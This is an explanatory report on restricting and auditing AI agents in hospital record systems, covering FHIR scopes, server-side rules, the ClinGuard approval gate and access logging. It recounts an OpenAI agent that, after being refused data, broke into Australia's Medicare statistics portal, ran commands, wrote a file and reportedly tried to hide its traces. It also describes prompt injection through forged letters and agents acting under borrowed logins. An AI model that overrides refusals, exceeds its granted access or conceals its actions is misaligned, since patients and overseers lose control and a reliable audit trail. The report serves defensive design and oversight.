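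A sensible rule is to grade each action by its likely consequences, apply both tests, and follow the stricter result. An action's grade should also rise as the operation approaches. An agent might move an operation that is still far off if the patient agrees and has not yet received any instructions.

### Why some health systems are waiting

Northwestern Medicine in Chicago uses agents for administration, documentation support and coding, where it can tolerate some errors. Eric Shelley, a vice president there, told Becker's Hospital Review that agents in high-stakes clinical work are still "in the first inning" because the tolerance for error is essentially zero. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said governance, security and monitoring have to come first, and that her organisation has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

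The research supports their caution. Xu and colleagues reviewed 223 studies and found only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies in live clinical settings. In simulated records, strong agents still leave out orders or behave differently from one run to the next.

Zero error is a poor standard for agents, though, because booking staff make errors too. The hospitals that are waiting are right to ask for evidence about agents, but they should also gather it about their present process.

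A silent trial would be a good first test. The agent would record the changes it would have made, while staff made their own decisions without seeing them. Independent reviewers would judge both sets of decisions without knowing which were the agent's, and check the effects on drugs, equipment and other patients. If they found no harmful changes among 3,000 the agent proposed, the hospital could be reasonably confident that the true rate of harmful changes was below about one in 1,000. If they found none among only 250, the number in Utah's first phase, the rate could still be as high as about 12 in 1,000.

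The hospital could then let the agent act in some clinics or on some days, chosen at random, and compare cancellations, idle time, staff hours and harm to patients with the rest. It would need to decide beforehand which results would justify giving the agent more authority and which would justify withdrawing it. Success with clinic appointments should not count as evidence that the agent can schedule surgery, because surgical schedules depend on different things.

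In surgery, filling empty operating slots is probably the best task to start with. The pre-operative clinic could keep a list of patients who can come at short notice, have current test results and take no drug that they would have to stop before surgery. The agent could offer the slot to these patients in an order set by staff, and book the first to accept if the right surgeon and equipment were available. The hip patient would not be on the list, because she takes apixaban.

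## A permission set for a pre-operative agent and the software that enforces it

An agent that prepares the hip patient's chart review needs much less authority than one that fills operating slots, because it doesn't have to change any entry that takes effect. It has to find out which anticoagulant she takes, how well her kidneys work and whether her documents all give the same side for the operation, then put its findings where her surgeon and the pre-operative clinic will see them.

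One reasonable set of permissions would be:

| Data | Read | Draft | Who makes changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | Yes | No, but its note may suggest a last apixaban dose | Surgeon, anaesthetist or clinic |
| Blood results, weight, diagnoses, allergies | Yes | No | Laboratory and clinical staff |
| Name, sex, date of birth, record number | Yes | No | Registration staff |
| Home address, passport number | No | No | Registration staff |
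| Surgical, anaesthetic and cardiology notes | Yes | A chart-review note | The author of each note |
| Psychiatric notes | No | No | The author of each note |
| Test orders | Yes | An unsigned order, such as a repeat kidney test | The clinician who signs |
| Booking request and consent form | Yes | No | Surgeon and patient |
| Surgical schedule | Her operation only | A request in the note | Booking staff |
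| Other patients' records | No | No | Not applicable |

The agent is not allowed to draft the booking request or the consent form, because its job includes comparing them. It also cannot draft an order to stop apixaban, because stopping a drug in FHIR normally means updating the existing medication order, and permission to update that order would let the agent stop the drug outright.

Excluding psychiatric notes has a small clinical downside. Some psychiatric drugs affect bleeding or anaesthesia, but they should appear in the medication orders, which the agent can read.

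### Writing the permissions as scopes

SMART on FHIR is a standard way for outside software to obtain limited access to a FHIR server. The software asks for scopes, and the hospital's authorisation server issues a token, a temporary digital pass, for the scopes it grants. HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines how to write them in its current version, 2.2.0. A scope for the hip patient's laboratory results looks like this, with the long identifier before the category name left out:

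```
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
```

The word before the slash sets whose data the scope covers. "Patient" means one patient, "user" means everything the logged-in person can access, and "system" is for software that runs with no user present. "Observation" is the FHIR resource type. The letters after the dot come from "cruds" (create, read, update, delete, search) and must stay in that order. The part after the question mark is an optional filter.

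The closest match to the table would be:

```
launch
patient/Patient.r
patient/MedicationRequest.rs
patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
patient/Condition.rs?category=problem-list-item
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
patient/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs
patient/DocumentReference.rs?category=clinical-note
patient/DocumentReference.c
patient/ServiceRequest.crs
patient/Appointment.rs
```

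The agent uses "launch" to find out from the EHR which patient's chart is open. "DocumentReference" covers notes and other documents, and "ServiceRequest" covers orders for tests and procedures. No scope in the list includes the permission letter "u" for update or "d" for delete, so the agent can't do either.

The list also leaves out wildcards, the "offline_access" scope and scopes in the older version 1 format. A wildcard such as "patient/\*.rs" would cover every resource type the server offers now and any it adds later, which might include genetic data. "offline_access" would let the agent renew its token after the surgeon has logged out. Version 1 scopes offer only "read" and "write", and "write" includes permission to update and delete, so a hospital that reuses an old configuration may grant more than it intends.

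These scopes suit an agent that the surgeon starts from an open chart. An agent that works through the next day's surgical list overnight has no open chart, so it would probably need "system" scopes, which can cover every patient. The hospital would then have to restrict the agent to the patients on the list by some other means.

### One permitted read and one refused change

Suppose the surgeon opens the hip patient's chart and starts the agent. The authorisation server grants the scopes and replies with a token, the patient's identifier and the list of what it granted (shortened here):

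```
{
  "access_token": "x7Qp...",
  "patient": "1001",
  "scope": "patient/MedicationRequest.rs patient/Appointment.rs ..."
}
```

The server may grant less than the software asked for, so the software should check the list before it starts work.

To find the anticoagulant, the agent proposes a search for active medication orders. Its software attaches the token and sends the search as a GET request.

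The FHIR server checks that the token is still valid, that its scopes allow searches of medication orders, and that the token is for patient 1001. The surgeon's permissions apply too, since a scope can't give the agent more access than the surgeon has. The server returns "200 OK" with the orders, including apixaban.

HL7 warns that a server can also return "200 OK" after leaving out results that the underlying permissions don't allow, so an empty list doesn't prove that a patient takes no anticoagulant. The agent should write in its note that the search returned no orders, and someone in the clinic should still ask the patient.

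Now suppose the agent tries to bring the operation forward from Thursday to Tuesday:

```
PATCH /Appointment/5001
[{ "op": "replace", "path": "/start",
   "value": "2026-11-10T08:30:00Z" }]
```

PATCH changes part of an existing entry, so it needs the letter "u". The token has only "rs" for appointments, so the server returns "403 Forbidden" and the operation stays on Thursday. This happens whether the agent misunderstood the surgeon, followed a false instruction in a letter or had a good reason.

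Even with the "u" added, the server could refuse the change because the surgeon isn't allowed to edit the theatre list, or because the server doesn't support updates to surgical bookings.

### Where scopes are too coarse

The scopes above allow more than the table does. "Patient.r" gives access to the patient's address and telephone number as well as her name and date of birth, because a scope covers whole entries rather than individual fields. "DocumentReference.rs" with the clinical-note filter may include psychiatric notes, which are also clinical notes.

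A hospital can't count on its FHIR server to support finer filters. *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, part of version 8.0.1 of HL7's US Core baseline for American FHIR servers, requires filters only for certain categories of Condition and Observation. It only recommends the clinical-note filter. HL7's example server configuration includes a filter for surgical procedures among service requests, which would suit this agent, but servers don't have to support it.

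This version of US Core requires scopes only for reading and searching. A server can meet the baseline without letting outside software write anything, and the baseline doesn't include appointments. HL7 has since published version 9.0.0.

**Draft or active orders.** The scope "ServiceRequest.c" lets the agent create both drafts that wait for a signature and active orders that the laboratory carries out. HL7 acknowledges this kind of problem with a simpler example, in which an app that needs to add blood pressure readings must ask for permission to create observations of any kind.

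The syntax does offer a possible answer, because the status of an order is something FHIR can search by:

```
patient/ServiceRequest.c?status=draft
```

However, the specification does not yet require servers to support any particular filter. Oracle told developers that its filters would cover only the category of conditions and observations. On such a server, the status filter would not work, and the hospital would have to allow every kind of new order or none.

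**Proposed or booked appointments.** Appointments have the same problem, because the permission to create one covers both proposed and booked entries. In the FHIR standard, someone who wants an appointment creates an entry with the status "proposed", and the people involved then accept or reject it. HL7 notes that a hospital's own rules may reject some requests automatically, for instance because that type of user may not request that type of appointment.

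Oracle's documents show that this depends on the interface. Oracle's *Create an appointment* describes a call that accepts either status, but another Oracle interface, documented under the same title, accepts only "proposed". An agent with the same create permission on both could book an appointment through the first but only request one through the second.

Even the safer design fails if the agent also has permission to update appointments. Oracle allows an appointment to go from "proposed" to "booked" or "cancelled", so the agent could file a proposal and then confirm it itself. Oracle's *Patch an appointment* requires a change to "booked" to include a time slot, which ensures that the booking is complete but doesn't establish who approved it.

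### The rule on the server

If the scopes can't separate a draft from a live entry, the hospital needs a rule that reads the content of each request. It can put this rule in the FHIR server or in a gateway, a program through which all the agent's requests must pass. For the pre-operative agent, the rule might be:

```
For requests from the pre-operative agent:
  ServiceRequest: allow POST only if status is "draft"
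                  and the order is on the approved test list
  Appointment:    allow POST only if status is "proposed"
  Any PUT, PATCH or DELETE: refuse
  Anything not listed above, except permitted reads: refuse
```

The agent's scopes don't include creating appointments, so the second line matters only if the hospital adds that permission later.

The rule accepts only the statuses it lists, because blocking only "active" orders would let through other statuses that the hospital's systems might act on. The hospital should also file a test draft and check that the laboratory ignores it.

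FHIR lets software bundle several requests into one "batch" or "transaction". SMART has no separate scopes for these, and HL7 advises servers to check each request inside the bundle. A gateway that checked only the outer message could let through an active order bundled with harmless searches.

If the server refuses all updates, the agent can't correct a draft it filed with the wrong test, so a clinician has to delete the draft. The hospital could let the agent edit its own unsigned drafts, but the server would then have to check the entry before and after each edit. Otherwise, the agent could turn a draft into an active order by changing one word.

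The hospital could also prevent the model from choosing the status. A small program could offer a tool called "propose test", take the name of the test from the model, and always set the status to "draft". This is simpler than checking every possible request, although the server rule is still useful in case the program has a bug.

### Whether the theatre schedule is reachable through FHIR

Some vendors let outside software read surgical bookings through FHIR. Orion Health's interface returns surgeries along with other scheduled appointments. Epic lets software only read and search for surgeries. It lists a booking operation only for an older version of FHIR, and that operation does not cover surgeries.

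Oracle supports FHIR booking only for appointment types based on a list of resources, such as particular staff or rooms, and not for those based on "order roles". A hospital would have to check whether its theatre bookings qualify.

So at an Epic hospital, the published FHIR interface would probably not let the agent move the hip replacement even if someone granted it an overly broad scope. That is reassuring but not enough, because SMART scopes control only requests that use a SMART token. There are other ways into the schedule:

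| Route | Why SMART scopes may not stop it | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| HL7 version 2 messages | They usually travel between systems over their own connection, without a SMART token | Keep the agent off that connection |
| A vendor's private interface | It may have its own accounts and permissions | Ask for a list of every interface the product uses |
| Screen automation | Software clicks through the ordinary screens as a user would | Don't give the agent a login to those screens |
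| A staff member's login | The EHR treats the agent as that person | Give the agent its own account |

Among the older message interfaces, Epic lists an outgoing one that notifies other systems of new, rescheduled and cancelled surgical cases. The only incoming surgical interface on the page records what happens during a case and when. For ordinary appointments, however, an incoming interface accepts new bookings, changes and cancellations. An agent connected to this interface might be able to cancel the heart scan that the anaesthetist is waiting for, even if it cannot move the hip replacement.

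Screen automation is probably the easiest way around the limits, since it needs no vendor interface for surgical bookings. If a booking clerk can drag an operation from Thursday to Tuesday, software with the clerk's login can do it too, and none of the scopes would apply.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing tool

A hospital could skip much of this work by giving the agent the surgeon's full permissions and telling it, "Never change the surgical schedule." The three kinds of limit fail in different ways:

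| Limit | What has to go wrong before the agent can move the operation |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The model misreads the instruction, loses track of it or follows other text that contradicts it |
| No tool for changing appointments | The software has a bug, or another tool is general enough to send the request |
| A token without update permission | The server fails to check the scope, or the agent finds another login |

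In the experiment on silent access, a false claim of approval could override even a strict written policy. A server that checks a token does not read such claims, so they cannot override its check.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* connects this to the "confused deputy", an older security problem in which someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into using that authority for them. An agent with the surgeon's full permissions could become a confused deputy if it obeyed a sentence in a forged letter. The paper proposes limiting an agent to the permissions that every party in the chain of delegation holds. The hip patient's surgeon may be able to prescribe, but the agent can't do so on the surgeon's behalf if its own role doesn't include prescribing.

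The paper also points out that permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Its example is an agent that may read confidential data and may send messages outside the organisation, but should not send any after reading the data. SMART scopes can't express this rule because they don't depend on what the agent has already done. The simplest solution for the pre-operative agent is to give it no tool for sending messages.

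A hospital still needs instructions in the prompt for work that permissions can't describe, such as checking the kidney result before suggesting when to stop apixaban, or pointing out that two letters disagree. It also needs permissions to limit the damage when the agent does its job badly.

### Fixed retrieval tools at Keio University Hospital

Tools can also grant narrower access than scopes. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed set of tools on real patient data at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced as a common format for connecting language models to tools.

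The agent, built on GPT-4.1, had five tools, none of which could write to the record. Four retrieved basic patient details, laboratory results, bacterial cultures and antibiotic treatment. The fifth calculated creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, from age, sex, weight and a blood test result.

Each retrieval tool ran a database query the researchers had written in advance. The model chose the tool and filled in the patient number and, for three of the tools, the dates. The antibiotics tool returned only drugs on a predefined list, so it gave much narrower access than a scope for all medication orders. A hospital could build a similar tool that returns only anticoagulants, and another that returns only the results needed to estimate kidney function.

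The tools read a data warehouse, a copy of the hospital's data that updated every 24 hours. This keeps the agent away from the live record, but the copy can be out of date. If the clinic changed the hip patient's anticoagulant this morning, an agent reading yesterday's copy would name the wrong drug.

Masayoshi and colleagues tested the agent on six tasks for eight patients who had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a bloodstream infection. They ran each task ten times and compared the agent's answers with ones physicians had prepared. The agent always chose the right tool, and it was nearly perfect on the simple tasks, which needed only one tool. On one laboratory task, however, it gave a wrong answer for one patient in half of the ten runs.

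The hardest task was counting the days of vancomycin after a patient's blood cultures became negative. For some patients, the agent got this wrong in all ten runs because it misread the dates or stopped at the wrong entry, even though the tools had returned correct data. Working out the last apixaban dose also requires calculating with dates, so a clinician would need to see the underlying entries as well as the answer.

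The agent also made mistakes when a task required the most recent result. It sometimes requested so many days of records that it exceeded the tool's record limit, and sometimes so few that it missed the result. The hospital could reduce this problem by offering a tool that returns the latest kidney test result.

The most worrying failure occurred in one run, when antibiotic data were unavailable and the agent reported two drugs that the prompt had used only as examples of the answer format. A read-only tool can't prevent this. If a failed search led the agent to report an anticoagulant that the hip patient doesn't take, the surgeon might plan around the wrong drug.

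The preprint describes a retrospective study of only eight patients, so it can't show how often such errors would occur in daily use. It's also unclear whether the tools would stop a wrong patient number, because the model supplied the number and the published description mentions no separate check. A hospital could instead have the software fill in the number from the open chart, so that the model never handles it.

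### How ClinGuard checks a proposal

Fixed tools and scopes limit what an agent can request, but they don't check whether a permitted action is sensible at that moment. ClinGuard, a system from Duke University, adds an approval gate that does some of that checking. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a layer between an AI agent and the hospital's systems. The agent can propose actions but has no permission to carry them out.

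For each proposal, ClinGuard records what the agent could see at that time and then runs five checks in order. It stops at the first check that fails. Wu and colleagues built rules only for transfers to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The last column below shows how the same checks might apply if the agent asked to bring the hip replacement forward:

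| Check | What it covers | The hip replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and privacy | Whether the agent may propose this action and use these data | Passes: it may file a request about this patient |
| 2. Evidence | Whether every claim points to a source | Passes: "last tablet on Monday" links to the clinic letter |
| 3. Pathway and policy | Whether the prerequisites are in place and no rule forbids the action | Fails: nobody has confirmed a new date for the last tablet |
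| 4. Completeness | Whether the proposal is complete and consistent | Not reached |
| 5. Risk and accountability | Who is responsible and who must sign | Not reached |

ClinGuard then returns one of four verdicts. "Approve" allows the action. "Revise" sends it back with instructions, such as to get a new stop date from the clinic. "Veto" blocks a prohibited action, and "escalate" passes the case to a named person.

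In the paper's worked example, the agent proposed sending a patient's referral papers to a nursing facility without a required screening form. ClinGuard returned "revise", blocked the submission and drafted a task for staff to obtain the form. A case manager's signature was also missing.

Most of these checks are fixed rules rather than language model outputs. When a rule depends on free text, a separate program extracts the fact and gives it a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, initially 0.9, ClinGuard treats the fact as unknown, and an unknown fact can't lead to approval. If a letter said only that the hip patient takes "a blood thinner", ClinGuard should ask someone to clarify rather than assume the drug is apixaban.

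Somebody has to write the rules, and Wu and colleagues require three kinds of test before a rule can block anything. For a rule that forbids moving an operation without a new stop date, these might be:

- a patient on apixaban with no new date, where the rule must block the move
- a patient who takes no anticoagulant, where it must not
- a patient whose letter doesn't name the drug, where it must leave the decision to a person

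After any change to the rules, staff replay stored cases. A named person must approve any action that the new version would allow and the old one would not. This precaution is sensible because a loosened rule causes no complaints until something goes wrong.

### From approval to execution

After approval, a connector, which is a small program with only the permissions that the action needs, carries out the action. ClinGuard signs its approval for the exact content of the action, so the connector should reject any version altered after approval.

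High-risk clinical orders stay drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. In the paper's example bundle, requests for physiotherapy and other consultations go to the order screen as drafts, and a follow-up appointment goes to the scheduling system as a request. The bundle marks patient leaflets "send". This seems reasonable for general advice on preventing falls, but a leaflet that tells the hip patient when to take her last apixaban tablet should count as high-risk.

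ClinGuard has three levels of autonomy. At level 0, it only records the agent's proposals for comparison. At level 1, a person must approve each action. At level 2, the agent can complete certain low-risk administrative tasks once all checks pass. A hospital grants each level for a particular task and unit, and ClinGuard automatically lowers the level if problems such as near misses or long delays increase.

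If ClinGuard can't confirm which rules are in force or can't write to its records, it authorises nothing. This prevents unchecked actions, but staff then need another way to do the work when the system is down.

### The hash-chained ledger

ClinGuard records every decision in a ledger. Each entry identifies the data the agent saw, what the agent proposed, the result of the checks, the action, the versions of the rules and the time. The ledger stores several of these as hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different hash.

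Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 3 = hash(contents of entry 3 + hash of entry 2)

If someone later edits entry 2 to show that a nurse had confirmed the hip patient's new stop date, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. In a test, checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second.

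The chain makes tampering visible but can't prevent it. Wu and colleagues point out that a privileged insider could delete the latest entries, or replace both the records and the software that checks them. They therefore require the hospital to publish the newest hash regularly to an outside party, keep the ledger on storage that can't be overwritten, and give an oversight body its own read-only copy.

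If the agent misread the clinic letter, the ledger will preserve the mistake even when the chain is intact. The ledger also covers only actions that pass through ClinGuard, so a change made through a clerk's login would appear, if at all, in the EHR's own access log.

### What the tests of ClinGuard leave open

ClinGuard has not run in live care. Wu and colleagues tested it on synthetic patients and on past records from a public research database. They do not claim that it improves safety or saves staff time. Three of them have applied for a patent on the methods.

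One test used five faulty versions of each of 200 proposals for synthetic patients. Each version had a different kind of fault, such as a missing document, an invented policy or outdated patient data. The relevant check flagged the faulty version but not the original in 91.1% of the 1,000 cases. The figure was 87.4% for 100 proposals based on the research database.

The checks caught four of the five faults at least 99% of the time. The fifth, a missing document, lowered the average because the screening form was also absent from all the original cases, so the check often flagged both versions. These results show that the rules work as written, but not how well ClinGuard would catch mistakes nobody had thought of, because the researchers derived the faults from the rules.

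Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A typical proposal took 24 to 28 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. The checks and record-keeping added about a tenth of a second.

A more serious gap is that ClinGuard approved none of the 674 proposals in its main performance test. Missing forms, insurance records and contact details contributed to this. The revision step resolved about two problems in each proposal that went through it, but every proposal still ended with a veto or a referral to a person. Only about a fifth contained a problem serious enough to block the action outright.

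A gate that approves nothing is safe only because it prevents every action. In a hospital, staff would have to review all 674 cases, and they might soon start approving them without much thought. The test also can't show how often ClinGuard would approve a harmful action.

The parts that matter most for the hip patient are the least tested. No proposal in the performance test listed a required signature, so the check for missing signatures never ran. The connector that would write to a commercial EHR exists only as a specification. Wu and colleagues note that vendors tightly restrict this kind of access, often through private interfaces and separate contracts. ClinGuard can't overcome those restrictions by itself.

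In a planned randomised trial at Duke, hospital units would switch from usual care to ClinGuard at different times. Each unit would start at level 0, then move to level 1, with a person approving every action that affects anyone outside the system. The main outcomes would be how long it takes to place patients in a nursing facility and how often staff have to redo the work.

Even a good result would not show that ClinGuard can protect a surgical schedule, because a hospital would first have to write rules for everything that depends on the date of an operation.

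## Unapproved agents, borrowed logins and what an access log must show

SMART scopes and ClinGuard can restrict only the agents that a hospital has connected to them. On 23 September 2024, an unapproved AI note-taker joined an online hepatology (liver medicine) meeting at a hospital in Ontario, Canada. It transcribed the doctors' discussion of seven inpatients, including the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. It then emailed 65 people a summary with access to the transcript.

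The tool was Otter.ai, and its account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital, describes two security gaps that gave the tool access to the meeting. The doctor had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. The meeting therefore stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year, and when he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, the tool found the link in that calendar. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, notes that the AI agent attended a meeting on the doctor's behalf after he had stopped attending them himself.

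The hospital discovered the breach only because of the email, and might never have known if the tool had sent its summary to the account holder alone. The EHR's access log would not have shown the breach, because the tool took everything from the conversation and never opened a chart.

The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told the recipients to delete the email. Of the 65, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. It also told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office made eight recommendations, including these:

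- Ask Otter.ai directly to delete the patients' information, and do the same in any similar breach.
- Delete the email from the accounts of the 12 people who had left.
- Audit how the hospital removes access, including calendar invitations, when staff leave.
- Hold every online meeting about patients behind a "lobby", where the host must admit each participant.

By then, the hospital had set up a firewall to block Otter.ai on its premises. The firewall would not have prevented this breach, because the tool belonged to someone who no longer worked there. Removing him from the invitation would have prevented it, and a meeting lobby probably would have too, if the host had checked the names.

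### How common unapproved agents are

A survey published in September 2026 suggests that many American hospitals have unapproved AI tools. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US health-care leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy, and 72% reported that AI tools or agents "are deployed without formal IT approval at least occasionally" (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*).

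*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report on unauthorised agents, omits the words "at least occasionally". Those words matter because the 72% includes both hospitals where one department once installed a transcription app and hospitals where nobody ever asks the IT department. The survey question also covers AI tools that can't act by themselves. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, the survey does not link any unapproved tool to an incident, and its report does not give a response rate or explain how the pollsters recruited people.

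Imprivata, which paid for the survey, sells a product that, according to Imprivata, finds unmanaged agents and gives approved ones their own identities.

It is difficult for leaders to control agents they don't know about, yet in the same survey, 86% of leaders were confident that they could fully control what agents do. Only 17% thought their existing methods of managing identity and access were sufficient without changes.

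Putting one executive in charge of AI doesn't seem to prevent unapproved deployments. Brinsa reports them at 73% of organizations where a chief AI officer was in charge, 54% where a chief information officer was, and 44% where a chief information security officer was. This is weak evidence that AI officers make unapproved deployments more common. They may look harder for unapproved tools, and since the overall figure is 72%, the other two groups were probably small.

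Health-care staff also write their own scripts and automations with AI coding assistants. Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) covers a survey about these tools by Paubox, an email security company. Nearly nine in ten leaders said that security or compliance staff always or usually review such code before it handles patient data. But seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security. These findings can both be true because reviewers only see the code that someone submits.

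Bettelheim writes that the worst outcomes security specialists fear are agents removing information, changing passwords or modifying doctors' orders. The article reports no cases of these. Neither of the two incidents it covers, the Ontario meeting and a breach in Australia, involved changes to any patient's treatment.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, local time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another agency.

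Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

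OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. Bettelheim also cites a claim by the Cloud Security Alliance, an outside industry group, that the agent appeared to try to hide traces of its activity. This claim is the group's interpretation, not an official finding.

Two details of the portal breach also matter for hospital records. First, the agent's task required only reading, yet it wrote a file, so giving an agent a read-only task does not prevent it from writing. Second, Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, not from its own monitoring. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese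 said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

### Why a borrowed login defeats both permission and audit

Staff can give a hospital agent a login, so it seldom needs to bypass access controls. Brinsa reports that in the Imprivata survey, 35% of organizations ran agents in clinical workflows under "delegated clinical identity", 16% used only service accounts (accounts for software), and 46% used a mix.

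Suppose the hip patient's surgeon gives the pre-operative agent the surgeon's own username and password. The EHR can't distinguish the agent from the surgeon, so the agent's narrow permissions no longer limit what it can do. It could draft an order to stop apixaban and then sign it.

A borrowed login also makes the access log unreliable. If the agent signs a wrong order at 14:12 under the surgeon's login, the log shows that the surgeon signed it. The surgeon may not remember the order. A surgeon who did make the mistake could blame the agent, and the log would not show which of them signed.

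If five agents share one service account to work on behalf of 200 clinicians, the log shows that software opened a chart, but not which agent opened it or for whom. The account also needs permissions for all five jobs, so each agent gets the permissions of the other four.

Logins were unreliable evidence before agents arrived. In a survey of 700 IT and security decision-makers in health care, manufacturing and other industries, reported in Imprivata's *Authentication Issues Cost Frontline Organizations Thousands of Working Hours Each Year* (2026), a third had seen frontline staff share credentials, and only 40% were very confident they could attribute access to the right person. Home-made software adds to the problem. More than half of the leaders in the Paubox survey said AI-generated code had contributed to passwords or access keys being written into the code. Anyone who can read the code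 can then use them until someone changes them.

### Naming the agent and the person it works for

"Delegated clinical identity" could describe a safe arrangement or an unsafe one. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the server can't tell the agent from the surgeon. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the server knows that it is acting for the surgeon. The contents of a delegated token might look like this:

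```
{
  "sub": "surgeon-204",
  "act": { "sub": "preop-agent-07" },
  "scope": "patient/MedicationRequest.rs patient/Appointment.rs",
  "exp": 1793974500
}
```

The first line identifies the surgeon, and "act", short for "actor", identifies the agent. The token expires at the time given in "exp", here 14:15 UTC on 6 November 2026. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token, and the log could record only the surgeon.

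With both names in the token, the server can check the permissions of each and record both in the log.

Standards specific to agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how organisations should identify AI agents, authorise them and record their actions. NIST was proposing a project and asking for comments, so hospitals can't treat the paper as a finished standard. According to Imprivata's (2026) summary, guidance for the US health sector recommends checking that every agent has a unique identity with documented capabilities and boundaries.

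**Expiry and revocation.** A stolen or misused token does less damage if it stops working soon. For software that runs with no user present, HL7 recommends tokens that last five minutes. Sean Kelly of Imprivata suggested to Bettelheim a "moat of credentials" that would let an agent do a task only for a specified time. In the case of the Ontario note-taker, by contrast, the doctor's invitation still worked 15 months after his reason for having it ended.

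Short-lived tokens don't help if the agent can keep requesting new ones, so the hospital has to be able to disable the agent's identity at the authorisation server. Some FHIR servers check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server, so a token already issued may keep working for a few minutes until it expires. Disabling the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, so if it cancelled the hip patient's heart scan at 14:12, the scan would stay cancelled after the agent was disabled at 14:13.

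A hospital must also know which agents to disable. In a separate post, Imprivata (2026) recommends an inventory of where agents run, which systems they can reach, who owns them and which workflows they may support. A hospital could link this inventory to its staff records so that it disables or reassigns a surgeon's agents when the surgeon leaves. Many organizations are not ready for a serious failure. In a survey covered by TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*, only 27% of respondents were confident that they could fully recover if an AI agent exposed administrators' credentials.

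### What hospitals must record

Under 45 CFR 164.312, part of the HIPAA Security Rule, hospitals must record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information and give each user a unique name or number. Another part of the rule requires them to review audit logs and access reports regularly.

The rule doesn't mention AI agents or list what each log entry must contain. It defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, so it is not entirely clear whether an agent needs its own identifier. But letting an agent use the surgeon's login fits badly with the rule's purpose of tracking each user separately.

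FHIR has two kinds of record for this. An *AuditEvent* describes an event in a system, such as a search, a login or a refused request. *Provenance* describes where an entry came from, including who created it, on whose behalf and from what sources.

If the pre-operative agent drafts an order for a repeat kidney test, an AuditEvent would record the request to create it. A Provenance record would show that the agent wrote the draft for the surgeon and used the last kidney result. When the surgeon signs, a second Provenance record should name the surgeon as having authorised the order. A read or a refused change normally has an AuditEvent but no Provenance record, because neither changes an entry.

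### A log entry for a refused schedule change

For the agent's refused attempt to move the hip replacement to Tuesday, a useful log entry would contain the following, with field names from FHIR release 4:

| Item | Entry | AuditEvent field |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 November 2026, 14:12:07 UTC | recorded |
| AI agent | Pre-operative agent 07, software version 3.2 | agent |
| Responsible person | Surgeon 204, who started the agent | agent (a second one) |
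| Patient | Patient 1001 | entity |
| Purpose | Treatment: pre-operative chart review | purposeOfEvent |
| Proposed action | Update appointment 5001: change the start from 12 November, 13:30, to 10 November, 08:30 | action and entity |
| Rule applied | Token has no update permission for appointments | outcomeDesc |
| Outcome | Refused (403 Forbidden); booking unchanged | outcome |

FHIR uses the word "agent" for anyone or anything that takes part in an event, so the surgeon and the software both count as agents. Naming the surgeon as responsible doesn't mean the surgeon asked for the change. To find out, an auditor would need the surgeon's original request and the documents the software had read, in case one contained a false instruction.

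The log entry for a proposed action needs both the old and the new time. An auditor who saw only "Update refused" could not tell whether the agent had tried to correct a typing error or bring an operation forward by two days. The entry also needs the software version, because the same agent may behave differently after an update.

The FHIR server's log misses some refused attempts. For example, if the agent has no tool for changing appointments, its own software rejects the attempt and the server receives nothing to log. The hospital therefore also needs the agent software's log of tool calls. Both logs should use the same request number so that an auditor can match their entries.

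### How an auditor would search the logs

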